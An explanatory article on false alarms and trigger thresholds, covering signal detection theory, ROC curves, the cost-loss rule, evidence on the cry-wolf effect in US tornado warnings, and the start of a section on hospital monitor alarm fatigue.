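# False alarms, missed alarms and how sensitive a trigger should be

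## What counts as a false alarm, and when a warning is worth acting on

A trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that starts a stated response when a signal crosses a stated level, called the threshold. Weather services use triggers to decide when to tell people to take shelter, and stock exchanges use them to decide when to halt trading. Hospital monitors sound at a set heart rate, clinical trials stop early once the evidence reaches a set strength, and several AI developers have named levels of dangerous ability at which they will apply stronger safeguards to a model. No threshold avoids all errors. A low one sometimes starts the response when nothing is wrong, which costs money and may make people less likely to believe the next alarm, while a high one may start the response late or not at all.

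In a household smoke alarm, the signal is smoke reaching a sensor, and the response is a noise loud enough to wake a sleeper. Cooking makes smoke too, so an alarm sensitive enough to detect a smouldering sofa early will sometimes go off when someone is cooking. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the share of homes with smoke alarms rose from under 10% in 1975 to over 95% in 2000, and deaths from home fires halved over the same period. NIST also warns that people who suffer from nuisance alarms may disable the device. In 2015, the US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) looked at fires where an alarm was present but did not operate. In 46% of those cases, the batteries were missing or disconnected. Nuisance alarms were the leading reason for disconnecting an alarm, so in some of those houses, earlier false alarms led to there being no warning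 of a real fire.

### Four outcomes and two fractions

Each time a trigger checks its signal, there are four possible outcomes. A hit is an alarm for a real event. A false alarm, or false positive, is an alarm when the event is not happening or does not follow. A missed alarm, or false negative, is an event with no alarm, or with an alarm that came too late to help. A correct silence, with no alarm and no event, is usually by far the most common outcome.

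People who complain about false alarms may mean either of two fractions. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless occasions on which the trigger fires, while the false alarm ratio is the share of alarms that are false. The two can differ enormously. For example, a detector might make one million checks, 100 of which coincide with a real event, and fire on 99% of the real events and 1% of the harmless checks. Its false-positive rate is 1%, but it raises 9,999 false alarms and 99 true ones, so its false alarm ratio is about 99%.

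| | Real event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Silence | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The false-positive rate is only 1%, but 9,999 of the 10,098 alarms are false, a false alarm ratio of 99%. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise a detector that is right 99% of the time, even though nearly every alarm the guard answers is false.

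The two differ because of the base rate, meaning how often the event happens. Here it is one in 10,000. If it were one in 100 and the detector stayed the same, a million checks would give 9,900 hits and 9,900 false alarms, so half the alarms would be real. Many of the events that people most want warning of are rare, which makes a high false alarm ratio close to unavoidable for them. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000), a review of yes-or-no decisions in medicine, engineering and public safety, gives an extreme case. The US Federal Aviation Administration had considered a detector of plastic explosives in luggage that would catch 95% of bombs and set off an alarm for 5% of harmless bags. In ordinary use, by one estimate, it would produce five million false alarms for each real bomb. That works out to about one bomb in every 95 million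 bags.

Specialists also confuse the two fractions. *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007), a paper by Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues on how to judge the accuracy of warnings, used "false alarm rate" to mean the false alarm ratio. Their 2009 *Corrigendum* corrected the error and reported that, of 26 articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals that used the terms between 2001 and 2007, 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. Anyone who reads a "false alarm rate" in print therefore has to check which denominator was used.

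The false-positive rate also applies to a single check. The more often a rule checks its signal, the more chances it has to fire by accident, so clinical trials with several planned analyses require stronger evidence at each one.

### Why moving the threshold trades one error for the other

False alarms and missed alarms both occur because harmless and dangerous conditions can produce the same reading. The standard account comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s to pick electronic signals out of noise and psychologists then adopted. It places all the evidence on one scale, from weak to strong. Harmless cases cluster towards the low end and real events towards the high end, but the two clusters overlap.

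Swets and colleagues use the example of glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve and often comes with high pressure in the eye. In their simplified figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 5 therefore comes from a healthy eye, and a reading of 45 from a diseased one. A reading of 25 could come from either, and choosing the threshold more carefully doesn't make it less ambiguous.

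*Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000), a popular version of the same work, shows how moving the threshold changes a glaucoma test's results. If doctors diagnose glaucoma at an eye pressure of 20 or more, they catch 90% of the diseased eyes and wrongly flag 50% of the healthy ones. At a threshold of 10, they catch nearly every case but wrongly flag many more healthy people. At 35, they wrongly flag very few healthy people but miss more than half of those with the disease. The hit rate is the share of diseased eyes at or above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of healthy eyes at or above it, so both rates rise when the threshold is lowered.

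The trade-off between missed alarms and false alarms varies from case to case. Swets and colleagues illustrate it for mammography with two thresholds. A radiologist who calls for further tests whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5% might find 80 of every 100 cancers and flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. With a 2% threshold, the radiologist might find 95 cancers and flag 50 healthy women. Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how common cancer is among the women tested. If five women in a thousand had cancer, the lower threshold would find less than one extra cancer per thousand women and raise about 300 extra false alarms.

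A graph called the ROC curve shows all these trade-offs at once. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name that comes from the curve's first use, assessing how well radar sets in the Second World War distinguished enemy planes from random interference. Ian Mason, building on Swets's work, brought the curve to weather forecasting in the early 1980s (Glahn, 2004). The horizontal axis is the false-positive rate, the vertical axis is the hit rate, and each possible threshold gives one point. A threshold so strict that the alarm never fires is at the bottom left, where both rates are zero, and one so lenient that it always fires is at the top right, where both are 100%. The points between them form an arc.

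A detector that does no better than chance gives a straight diagonal line. The better the evidence, the more the curve bows towards the top left corner. The area under the curve is a common measure of accuracy, and is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.85 in the eye-pressure example.

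The curve distinguishes a change in a detector's threshold from an improvement in the detector, which a simple count of errors cannot do. Changing the threshold moves the detector along its curve, so one kind of error becomes less common and the other more common. Only better information moves it to a higher curve, where both can become less common. An agency that raises its threshold and then announces fewer false alarms must therefore also report how missed alarms changed before it can show an improvement.

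Swets and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which better information made radiologists more accurate. Six general radiologists in community hospitals read 118 mammograms in their usual way. Months later they read them again with a checklist of features that specialists had helped to choose and a computed probability of cancer for each case. The area under their ROC curve rose from 0.81 to 0.87. With false positives held at 20%, they would find 80% of cancers instead of 67%, or with the hit rate held at 67%, they would cut false positives from 20% to 8%. In a referral hospital where 32% of 1,000 patients had cancer, that means 42 more cancers found or 82 fewer false alarms. Swets and colleagues caution that the advantage might be smaller at a more lenient threshold, which radiologists had probably adopted since the experiment because a less invasive biopsy had made false positives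 less harmful.

It is less clear how much smoke alarms have improved. A new edition of the American standard, the first to include a test for nuisance alarms, took effect on 30 June 2024. According to the standards body UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), the test places the alarm ten feet from an electric range while frozen hamburgers cook under the broiler. *Performance of New Smoke Alarms* (Mensch, Veley and Cleary, 2024) compared new alarms with older designs in selected cooking scenarios and found that the new ones as a group were not clearly better at staying silent. But new alarms also have to pass stricter tests on flaming and smouldering fires. If they detect fires better and go off no more often during cooking, they are better at telling the two apart, and the makers have used the whole gain to detect more fires rather than to reduce false alarms.

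### When a warning is worth acting on

The right threshold for a trigger depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so knowing the trigger's accuracy isn't enough to set it. People often reuse a threshold from a setting where the errors had different consequences. Swets and colleagues give the example of early HIV antibody tests. Their makers had set the thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false positive wastes a pint of blood. Clinics then used the same thresholds to diagnose people, even though a false positive would frighten the patient and lead to more tests.

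The simplest way to bring costs in is the cost-loss rule, which meteorologists have used for decades. Suppose that responding to a warning costs C, and that responding to a real event averts a loss of L. Let p be the probability that the event is coming. Whoever responds pays C either way. Whoever does nothing pays nothing if the event stays away and L if it comes, which averages out at p × L. Responding is the cheaper course when C is less than p × L, or

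p > C/L.

If a response costs 1 and averts a loss of 20, it is worth making whenever the probability of the event exceeds 5%, which is the cost divided by the loss averted. Only the loss that the response would avert counts. A shelter that saves half the people in it averts half the loss of one that saves everyone, so the threshold for using it is twice as high.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10, answering a cry costs the village $60. A wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs it $600. The ratio is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely, and up to 90% of his cries could be false without any mistake on his part. On this reading, the villagers were wrong to stop responding after two or three false alarms. A guide to checking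 forecasts from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR similarly says that deliberately forecasting a rare event too often may be justified where a miss costs a great deal, as with fog at airports.

Of the 10,098 alarms from the detector with the 99% false alarm ratio, 99 are real, so the probability of an event after an alarm is just under 1%. Under the rule, acting on an alarm makes sense if the loss averted is more than about 102 times the cost of the response. That is easily true for a smoke alarm, where the response is a walk to the kitchen, but it might not be for an order to evacuate a city. A high false alarm ratio therefore doesn't prove that a threshold is wrong, though it does set a minimum for how much must be at stake.

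Costs and base rates together also pick out the best point on the ROC curve. The slope of the curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio there: how many times more probable that strength of evidence is when the event is real than when it is not. Swets and colleagues give a formula for the best slope, which in the terms of the cost-loss rule becomes

S = (probability of no event ÷ probability of event) × C/(L − C).

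The second factor compares the cost of a false alarm, C, with the net loss from a miss, which is the loss minus the cost of the response that would have averted it. With a base rate of one in 10,000, a cost of 1 and a loss of 20, S is about 526. An alarm from the detector above multiplies the odds of a real event by only 99, because it fires on 99% of real events and 1% of harmless ones. The detector would need a much stricter threshold or much better evidence for its alarms to justify that response.

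### What a false alarm costs later

The cost-loss rule ignores how each warning affects later ones. In the fable, the damage came later, when nobody answered. The cry-wolf effect is a fall in people's response to later alarms caused by earlier false ones, and K is its cost per false alarm, in the same money as C and L. A miss may also do damage beyond the loss itself, for instance by convincing people that the warning system is useless, and M is the cost of that damage. The following extension of the rule is an illustration, not an established formula.

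Whoever sounds the alarm now pays C for the response, plus K if the event does not come, which averages C + (1 − p)K. Whoever stays silent pays L + M if the event comes, which averages p(L + M). Sounding the alarm is the cheaper course when

p > (C + K)/(L + K + M).

With C at 1, L at 20 and both new terms at zero, the threshold is 5%. Raising K to 4 lifts it to about 21%, and raising M to 4 as well lowers it only to about 18%. K has the larger effect here because C is small. Adding 4 increases the loss from a false alarm from 1 to 5, but increases the loss from a miss only from 20 to 24.

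In Roulston and Smith's model, a lower warning threshold produces more false alarms, which reduce the share of people who heed a warning. The forecaster therefore has to weigh warning more often against having each warning heeded less. The simplest case assumes that the share who respond equals the threshold (if the forecaster warns at a 30% probability, 30% of people act), that all forecast probabilities are equally common, and that responding costs almost nothing. The benefit of the warnings is then proportional to t − t³, where t is the threshold, and it peaks when t is 1/√3, or about 58%. If false alarms didn't reduce compliance, the best threshold would be close to zero.

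The UK Met Office was then using a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, and Roulston and Smith offer imperfect compliance as a possible justification. The match is suggestive at most, because they chose the compliance formula for its simplicity and did not fit it to anyone's behaviour. Their other results are less favourable to high thresholds. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, raising the threshold to about 30% cut expected costs by more than half when people were mildly intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts were common. When people were very intolerant and confident forecasts were rare, raising it cut costs by less than 5%, because such people act only on near-certain warnings, which were hardly ever issued.

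Practitioners clearly worry that K is large. Swets and colleagues report that aviation officials had asked whether pilots would keep responding quickly if only one cockpit alarm in 20 were true, and that the Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airliners' collision-warning devices turned off because they distracted pilots and controllers so badly. Buyers of cockpit alarms still kept specifying a high hit rate without mentioning false positives. These worries don't establish how large K is, and K can't be derived algebraically. Roulston and Smith call the link between false alarms and compliance poorly understood, and researchers still disagree about how far the cry-wolf effect exists in real life.

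### Close calls, and alarms that prevent the event

Measuring K, or judging a threshold by its record, requires a count of false alarms. Counting them can be hard because real alarms are often partly right, while the table of four outcomes only has room for alarms that were followed by an event and alarms that were not. For example, a tornado may touch down just outside the warned area, or a few minutes after the warning expires.

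Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) argued that a warning off by two minutes deserves a different score from one off by two hours, and that a simple split into success and failure denies forecasters credit for close calls. They proposed a scale that runs from unwarned events through under-warned, perfectly warned and over-warned events to false warnings, according to how far the warning erred in intensity, place and time. Terms also vary. *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a University College London briefing note by Brenda Mackie, uses "near miss" for an event that came without a warning and could have done harm but did not.

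*Tornado False Alarms on Days with No Reported Tornadoes*, by Hannah Barnes, Brotzge and Erickson, suggests how much the choice of boundary matters. It examines 13,593 American tornado warnings from 2000 to 2004 that had no confirmed tornado within their area and time limits. The standard count treats all of these false alarms alike, but only 4,300 of them (31.6%) fell on a day when the forecast office confirmed no tornado anywhere in its territory. The Tallahassee office issued 70 false alarms on 15 September 2004, a day with 18 confirmed tornadoes, as Hurricane Ivan approached. The Nashville office issued 40 on 18 February 2000, when its part of Tennessee had no reports of tornadoes, high winds or large hail.

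Not all 9,293 warnings should be relabeled as close calls, because an office's territory covers many counties, and a tornado at the far end of it doesn't justify the warning for a family that spent the evening in a cellar. But the count of false alarms can also be too high, because weak or brief tornadoes in empty country often go unconfirmed, and correct warnings for them are then recorded as false alarms.

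False alarms are harder to identify when people can prevent the event, because a successful response removes the evidence that the warning was right. Nobody can stop a tornado, so a tornado warning can be checked against what happens. But a pilot who hears a wind-shear alarm and circles the field before landing will never learn what would have happened on the first approach. Suppose that a trigger fires 100 times, each time on a real danger, and that the response prevents 80 of the disasters. The log will contain 20 hits and 80 apparent false alarms, which gives a false alarm ratio of 80% for a trigger that never fired wrongly. A more effective response would raise that ratio further.

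One of Swets and colleagues' rules for testing a diagnostic system is that its output must not affect how the truth is determined. They have in mind cases where doctors use a scan to help decide which patients were really ill, so the scan is judged partly against itself and scores too well. A self-defeating warning, which prompts people to prevent what it predicted, breaks the same rule but makes the system look worse than it is.

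Mackie defends such warnings by comparing them to fire insurance, which is not a mistake just because the house never burns down. This is right about any single warning, but it fails as a general defence because the operator of a worthless alarm could say the same every time. Forecasts that state a probability can be tested by collecting, for example, all the occasions on which the forecaster gave 10% and checking whether the event followed about one time in ten. But this test works only if the response does not affect whether the event happens. If it does, somebody has to estimate what would have happened without the response, using similar cases in which nobody acted or physical traces of the danger. People who paid for the response and people who ordered it have reason to estimate differently.

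## Tornado warnings and whether false alarms reduce public response

The US National Weather Service issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to a presentation by Graham (2026), and in a normal year most warnings are false alarms. If false alarms make people ignore later warnings, the effect should appear here. Researchers have looked for it in casualty records, telephone interviews and laboratory games, and have found conflicting results.

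### How the Weather Service warns and keeps score

The National Weather Service's Storm Prediction Center issues a tornado watch, which usually lasts six to eight hours, when conditions favour tornadoes. A warning is more urgent and covers a smaller area. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025), a local forecast office issues one when someone sees a tornado or radar indicates one, for example by showing intense rotation. Sirens, broadcasters and mobile phones then carry the warning to the public.

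Forecasters weigh several factors, not just a single reading, when deciding whether to issue a tornado warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) list radar data, reports from the ground, the population at risk and even "gut or instinct" among these factors. The threshold is the amount of evidence a forecaster wants before warning, and it can rise or fall across the country without any change to the rules.

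The National Weather Service judges its warnings by three scores, according to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commerce Department's inspector general. The false alarm ratio has a goal of 71% or less. The probability of detection is a hit rate, with a goal of at least 72%. Staff divide each tornado's life into one-minute segments, calculate the share that fell inside a warning, and average the result over the year's tornadoes. Lead time is the time between the warning and the tornado's arrival, with a goal of at least 13 minutes. Staff average it over the same segments, counting unwarned ones as zero. None of these scores is a false-positive rate, which would require a count of all the storms for which forecasters correctly issued no warning.

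At a ratio of 71%, about 2,140 of the warnings in 2025 would have been false alarms. The goal was once stricter, but the National Weather Service loosened it after missing it. Its *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006) lists goals of 70% for fiscal 2004, 73% for 2005 and 75% for 2006, and actual ratios of 74% in 2004 and 77% in 2005. The service explained the 2005 miss by saying that, in surveys, emergency managers and the media had found a higher ratio "tolerable" if it brought longer notice and better detection. Trainor and colleagues put the ratio at 74% over the five years before their paper.

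The latest evaluation, by Bewley and colleagues, covers warnings up to fiscal 2022. The service had met its false alarm goal in nine of the previous 12 years but had not met either of its other two goals since fiscal 2011.

The lead-time score also makes the service look slightly better than its public definition implies, because it counts notice given after touchdown to places farther along the tornado's path. The Commerce Department's website describes lead time as the gap between the warning and the tornado, which most readers would take to mean notice before touchdown. On 13 December 2022, a tornado near Dallas was on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came seven minutes after it touched down. People at the start of its path had no notice, but the official method gave a lead time of 2.65 minutes. Bewley and colleagues found that this method added 0.85 minutes, or 12%, to the service's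 average lead time.

The scores also don't measure whether warnings achieve their purpose of getting people into shelter. The service has no data on how the public responds to its warnings, so evidence on the cry-wolf effect has had to come from outside the scoring system. Bewley and colleagues recommended an assessment of public response, and the service's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), agreed.

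### Experiments, casualties and surveys

Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes laboratory experiments from a 1984 book by Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, who threatened people with painful shocks and then cancelled them. Every false alarm made the warnings less credible. But his subjects could be sure an alarm was false, while nobody officially tells the public that a tornado warning was false. People can also trust a warning less and still take shelter, so a loss of credibility does not necessarily reduce response.

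In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn measured decisions as well as trust. According to Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), 354 psychology students played a contractor who decided each day whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. By the cost-loss rule, they should have salted whenever the probability of freezing exceeded 20%.

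Some students received advice from a decision aid. At the normal setting, 29 of its 45 recommendations to salt (64%) were false alarms, compared with 38 of 56 (68%) at a more cautious setting. The students who saw the extra false alarms followed the advice less, trusted it less and made worse decisions, an effect LeClerc and Joslyn described as moderate. The more cautious advice was still well worth following, because salting on all 56 occasions would cost $56,000 and avert 18 penalties totalling $90,000.

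This is good evidence that false alarms can make people comply less, because the experimenters controlled how many each student saw. It is weaker evidence about tornadoes, because the students risked prize money and made dozens of similar decisions in quick succession. That made it much easier to learn the alarm's record than it would be over ten years of living in Oklahoma.

The best-known evidence from real tornadoes is Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They used a regression to compare tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false alarm ratios, controlling for other factors. A rise of one standard deviation in the local ratio increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%, depending on how they defined the local area and the period for counting false alarms. The national ratio fell during those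 years, and they estimated that this reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

These effects are large and concern the outcome that matters most, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people took shelter. They inferred a weaker response from the casualties, so anything else that makes tornadoes deadlier in places with many false alarms could produce the same pattern. Deaths are also rare. In its reply to Bewley and colleagues, NOAA said that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, and that half of the deadly ones kill one person. A few disasters can therefore strongly influence any estimate.

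Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households in places that had just had a tornado or a warning, and completed 804 interviews about 17 events. They asked what people had done and compared the answers with the county's actual false alarm ratio over three years. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to have acted. A ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action (coefficient −0.020 per percentage point) and 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing (−0.049).

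For comparison, people without a family emergency plan had 54% lower odds of taking any action. The false alarm ratio would have to rise by almost 40 points to be associated with an equal drop. Trainor and colleagues called their result the first direct quantitative evidence linking false alarm ratios to protective behaviour, and urged "significant caution" in interpreting it.

Only 11% of the sample responded, and women and people over 65 were overrepresented. A more serious problem is that the 804 respondents came from places with no more than 17 different local false alarm ratios. The events were also very different. One was a violent tornado in Riley County, Kansas, two were false alarms in Tulsa and Denver, and one was a tornado in the Bronx that the service had missed. People presumably shelter more readily from a storm that looks frightening. With so few places, the more frightening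 storms could by chance have occurred where false alarm ratios were low, and this could account for much of the result.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link in a larger sample, drawn from four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people took protective action. They concluded that worries about a complacent public may be overblown.

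Older research on other hazards also found little sign of the effect. Trainor and colleagues cite Dow and Cutter's 1998 study of repeated hurricane evacuations, which found that false alarms did not significantly affect people's later decisions about whether to evacuate. People may forgive false alarms about hurricanes more easily, though, because they can watch on television as the hurricane turns away at the last moment. An unnecessary evacuation may then feel more like a close call than a mistake.

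In July 2020, a crew working on the dam warning system in Carnation, Washington, accidentally set it off, and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed. People got into their cars and jammed the roads. Nautilus reported eight false alarms over four years, and the mayor said that when he drove to the evacuation site after each alarm, nobody else came. One town's experience can't establish a general rate, but it suggests that people respond differently to a broken siren than to a forecast that turns out wrong.

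A more recent experiment by Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) compared the effects of false alarms and missed alarms. Online participants received ten seasonal forecasts and points to spend on protection against extreme seasons. Participants whose forecasts produced many false alarms spent less on protection than those with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not there was a warning, because they had stopped trusting forecasts of a safe season.

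Missed alarms therefore do lasting harm too. After many of them, people may pay for protection they don't need, whereas many false alarms may lead people not to protect themselves when they should. Unneeded protection is often the safer error, though it is expensive if it means moving out of the house.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, which depend on housing, the time of day and luck as well as on response. Trainor and colleagues asked people how they had behaved in a recent event. In another 2015 study, Ripberger and colleagues linked false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the Weather Service, and linked lower trust to what people said they would do in a hypothetical tornado. A small fall in the share of people sheltering might show up in one measure but not another.

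Residents also tend to underestimate the local false alarm ratio. Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate how common false alarms were in their area from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), and 64.8% answered 1 or 2, even though the actual ratio in most of the areas was over 50%. In their regressions, the actual ratio did not predict the perceived one, and the perceived ratio did not predict behaviour. Lim and colleagues also found that people thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and that actual and perceived ratios were uncorrelated.

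This is hard to reconcile with the simplest cry-wolf explanation, in which people notice that most warnings are false and stop responding. If they haven't noticed, it's unclear how the actual false alarm ratio could affect whether they shelter. They might lose the habit of sheltering without keeping track of false alarms, or copy neighbours who have lost it. Or the ratio might have no effect, and be higher in places where people shelter less for other reasons.

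Lim and colleagues found that people who perceived more false alarms were more likely to take protective action. This may be because people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take more precautions. The survey can't show whether this is the reason or whether false alarms themselves lead people to take precautions, though the second would be surprising.

People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41.1% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, 35.2% described a warning given without good cause, and 6.8% described a malfunction or a test of the sirens. Some in the second group thought they were being lied to. Two people could therefore live through the same ten warnings and honestly report different numbers of false alarms.

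Confounding is hard to rule out in any study that compares places. Bewley and colleagues found that false alarm ratios varied widely between forecast offices, even where tornadoes were about equally common, and could not identify the cause. If storms in some areas are harder to read on radar and also harder for residents to see coming, those areas could have more false alarms and more deaths without any cry-wolf effect. The regressions adjust for some of these differences, but only those that the researchers measured.

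The experiments don't have this problem, and they found that false alarms reduce compliance, so the effect is probably real. Its size outside the laboratory is much less certain. The casualty estimates suggest that it is large enough to matter, but the largest survey found no effect. K, the later cost of each false alarm in the extended cost-loss rule, is probably above zero, but the evidence isn't good enough to use K to set a national warning threshold.

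### Fewer warnings after Joplin

The Weather Service changed its practice anyway. In April 2011, tornadoes killed 252 people in Alabama in a single day, and in May another devastated Joplin, Missouri. The service's study of Joplin concluded that frequent sirens had left many residents "desensitized or complacent", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Harold Brooks, a scientist at the National Severe Storms Laboratory, told the newspaper that this finding was a key reason for the new attention to false alarms.

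No one announced a new threshold. Forecasters waited for more evidence before warning, and the scores changed as follows.

| Score | 2011 | 2015 | Current goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm ratio | 73% | 70% | At most 71% |
| Probability of detection | 75% | 58% | At least 72% |
| Lead time | 15 minutes | 8 minutes | At least 13 minutes |

Brooks said that forecasters' skill had not changed and that they were using "a higher threshold for warning", which is a move along the ROC curve. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) tracks the scores from 1986 to 2016, using measures that stayed consistent when the service changed its official ones. Bewley and colleagues cite that paper for the same explanation, although they could not determine the cause of the decline themselves.

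In the table, the false alarm ratio fell only three points while detection fell 17, but the ratio understates how many false alarms disappeared, because the total number of warnings fell too. As a rough calculation, if each detected tornado counts as one correct warning, every 100 tornadoes would have brought 75 correct warnings and about 203 false ones in 2011, and 58 correct warnings and about 135 false ones in 2015. The higher threshold removed a third of the false alarms, or about four for each additional tornado missed.

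On these figures, the warnings that forecasters stopped issuing would have been right about 20% of the time, only slightly less often than the 27% for all warnings in 2011. If false alarms do no later harm, dropping such warnings makes sense only when the burden of sheltering is more than a fifth of the loss it would avert. A few minutes in a hallway is a very small burden compared with being killed, so for dangerous tornadoes the case for the change depends heavily on the cry-wolf effect.

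Warnings avert much less loss when tornadoes are weak. Eric Waage, an emergency manager in Minnesota, told the Monitor that in most of his state the weakest tornadoes hit cornfields and forests. The national detection score mostly reflects weak tornadoes, because those rated EF0 to EF2, the bottom three of six strength categories, have made up 97% of confirmed tornadoes since 2008. The score could therefore fall a long way without much change in detection of the strongest tornadoes. Bewley and colleagues found that the service had met its lead-time goal throughout for tornadoes rated EF3 or above. Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024) point out in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle* that the official goals are the same for tornadoes of every intensity.

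Differences in tornado strength also make it harder to compare years. Strong tornadoes have longer lead times, which suggests that they are easier to warn of. If they are, 2011 would have had good scores at any warning threshold because it had so many of them, and some of the later decline would have happened even without a change in threshold.

Whether the change saved lives is still in dispute. James Spann, a television meteorologist in Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80% of warnings had been false, told the Monitor he had no doubt that the high ratio killed people in 2011. He was willing to lose some lead time to reduce it. Kevin Simmons also saw merit in cutting false alarms. But in their 2009 paper, he and Sutter found that false alarms and lead times had about equal effects on casualties. They concluded that the service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms for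 better detection, or the reverse.

Brooks was more cautious, calling social science on the question difficult and often inconclusive. The Monitor noted that no season like 2011 had yet tested the new approach. Comparing deaths before and after the change wouldn't show whether it worked, because a single tornado through a city can affect the death toll more than several years of better or worse warnings. The service would need to know whether people near a tornado were more likely to shelter after 2011, and it didn't collect that information.

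### Probabilities and severity tiers

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms because forecasters issue fewer warnings. Forecasters can also state how likely a tornado is, giving a lower probability when the evidence is weak. If they give a 30% chance and no tornado comes, that doesn't make the forecast wrong, and it may reduce trust less than a warning that seemed to mean one was certain.

In LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting game, adding the probability of freezing to the advice improved compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did. The comparison somewhat favors the probability, because false alarms fell only from 68% to 64%. Still, giving the probability doesn't require missing more freezing nights, whereas raising the warning threshold usually does.

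*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, another experiment based on a cost-loss game, found that the best message depends on what the forecaster wants people to do. Recommendations alone were better at persuading people to carry on as normal, but probabilities were better at persuading them to take precautions, because a plain instruction to act implied false certainty and was more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Messages that included both kept most of the advantages of each. The experiment found little evidence that explaining how the risk figures led to the recommendation was an adequate substitute for giving the figures.

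A probability also lets people set their own threshold by weighing the effort of taking shelter against the harm it might prevent, whereas a yes-or-no warning applies the forecaster's threshold to everyone. Someone in a mobile home has to leave for a sturdier building, which takes time but may prevent a very large loss, while someone in a brick house can walk downstairs. Judging a probability is harder than following an instruction, though, and neither game tested it on frightened people with eight minutes to act. The case for adding a probability to the instruction is therefore stronger than the case for replacing the instruction with one.

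Severity tiers instead attach stronger messages to more dangerous events. The Weather Service has three: the watch, the warning and the tornado emergency, which it reserves for the most severe threats. Tiers can reduce the harm from a false alarm if people are told to do less when the danger is lower, or if a false ordinary warning doesn't make them less likely to believe a tornado emergency. The experiments on probabilities didn't test either possibility.

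Tiered warnings are also limited by how rare strong tornadoes are. If 71% of warnings are false, 29 in every 100 come before a tornado. Only about 3% of tornadoes are rated EF3 or above, so about one warning in 100 comes before a tornado that strong. Forecasters would have to identify that one while the storm was still developing. If they used the top tier freely, most top-tier warnings would be false alarms, but if they used it sparingly, some of the worst tornadoes would arrive under an ordinary warning that people had learned to take less seriously.

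The service currently plans to give probabilities to forecasters first. In its reply to Bewley and colleagues, NOAA described work to build probabilistic hazard information into the software that forecasters use to write warnings. A related system, Warn-on-Forecast, uses computer models to predict dangerous storms before radar shows rotation. The National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 In a Flash* (2025) says that the system moved to the Weather Service as a demonstration in 2025, and that in March forecasters using it alerted first responders in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before a strong tornado. The laboratory developed the system and chose the example, so it doesn't show how often such early alerts would be false. Forecasters usually have weaker evidence when they warn earlier, and Brooks told the Monitor that lengthening lead times without adding many more false alarms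 would require much better forecasting.

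## Hospital monitor alarms and the response of trained staff

Hospitals are a better place to look for the cry-wolf effect than households that receive tornado warnings. Those warnings come only occasionally, and nobody records how the family responds. Nurses hear alarms all day, are trained and required to answer them, and work where researchers can time their responses to the second. Hospital staff call the effect alarm fatigue, which usually means that they respond slowly or not at all because so many earlier alarms needed no action, although Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) note in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* that the field has no agreed definition.

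### What sets off a bedside monitor

A bedside monitor measures a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a reading crosses an upper or lower limit. Its software also checks for dangerous heart rhythms, and separate technical alarms signal faults such as a loose electrode.

The limits produce many alarms. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a cardiac unit at Boston Medical Center had 87,823 audible alarms a week, or about one every seven seconds, before it changed its settings. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported up to several hundred alarms per patient per day, depending on the unit, in its 2013 alert *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals*. It estimated that 85% to 99% of alarms need no clinical intervention, often because the limits are too tight for the patient, an electrode has dried out or a sensor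 is in the wrong place.

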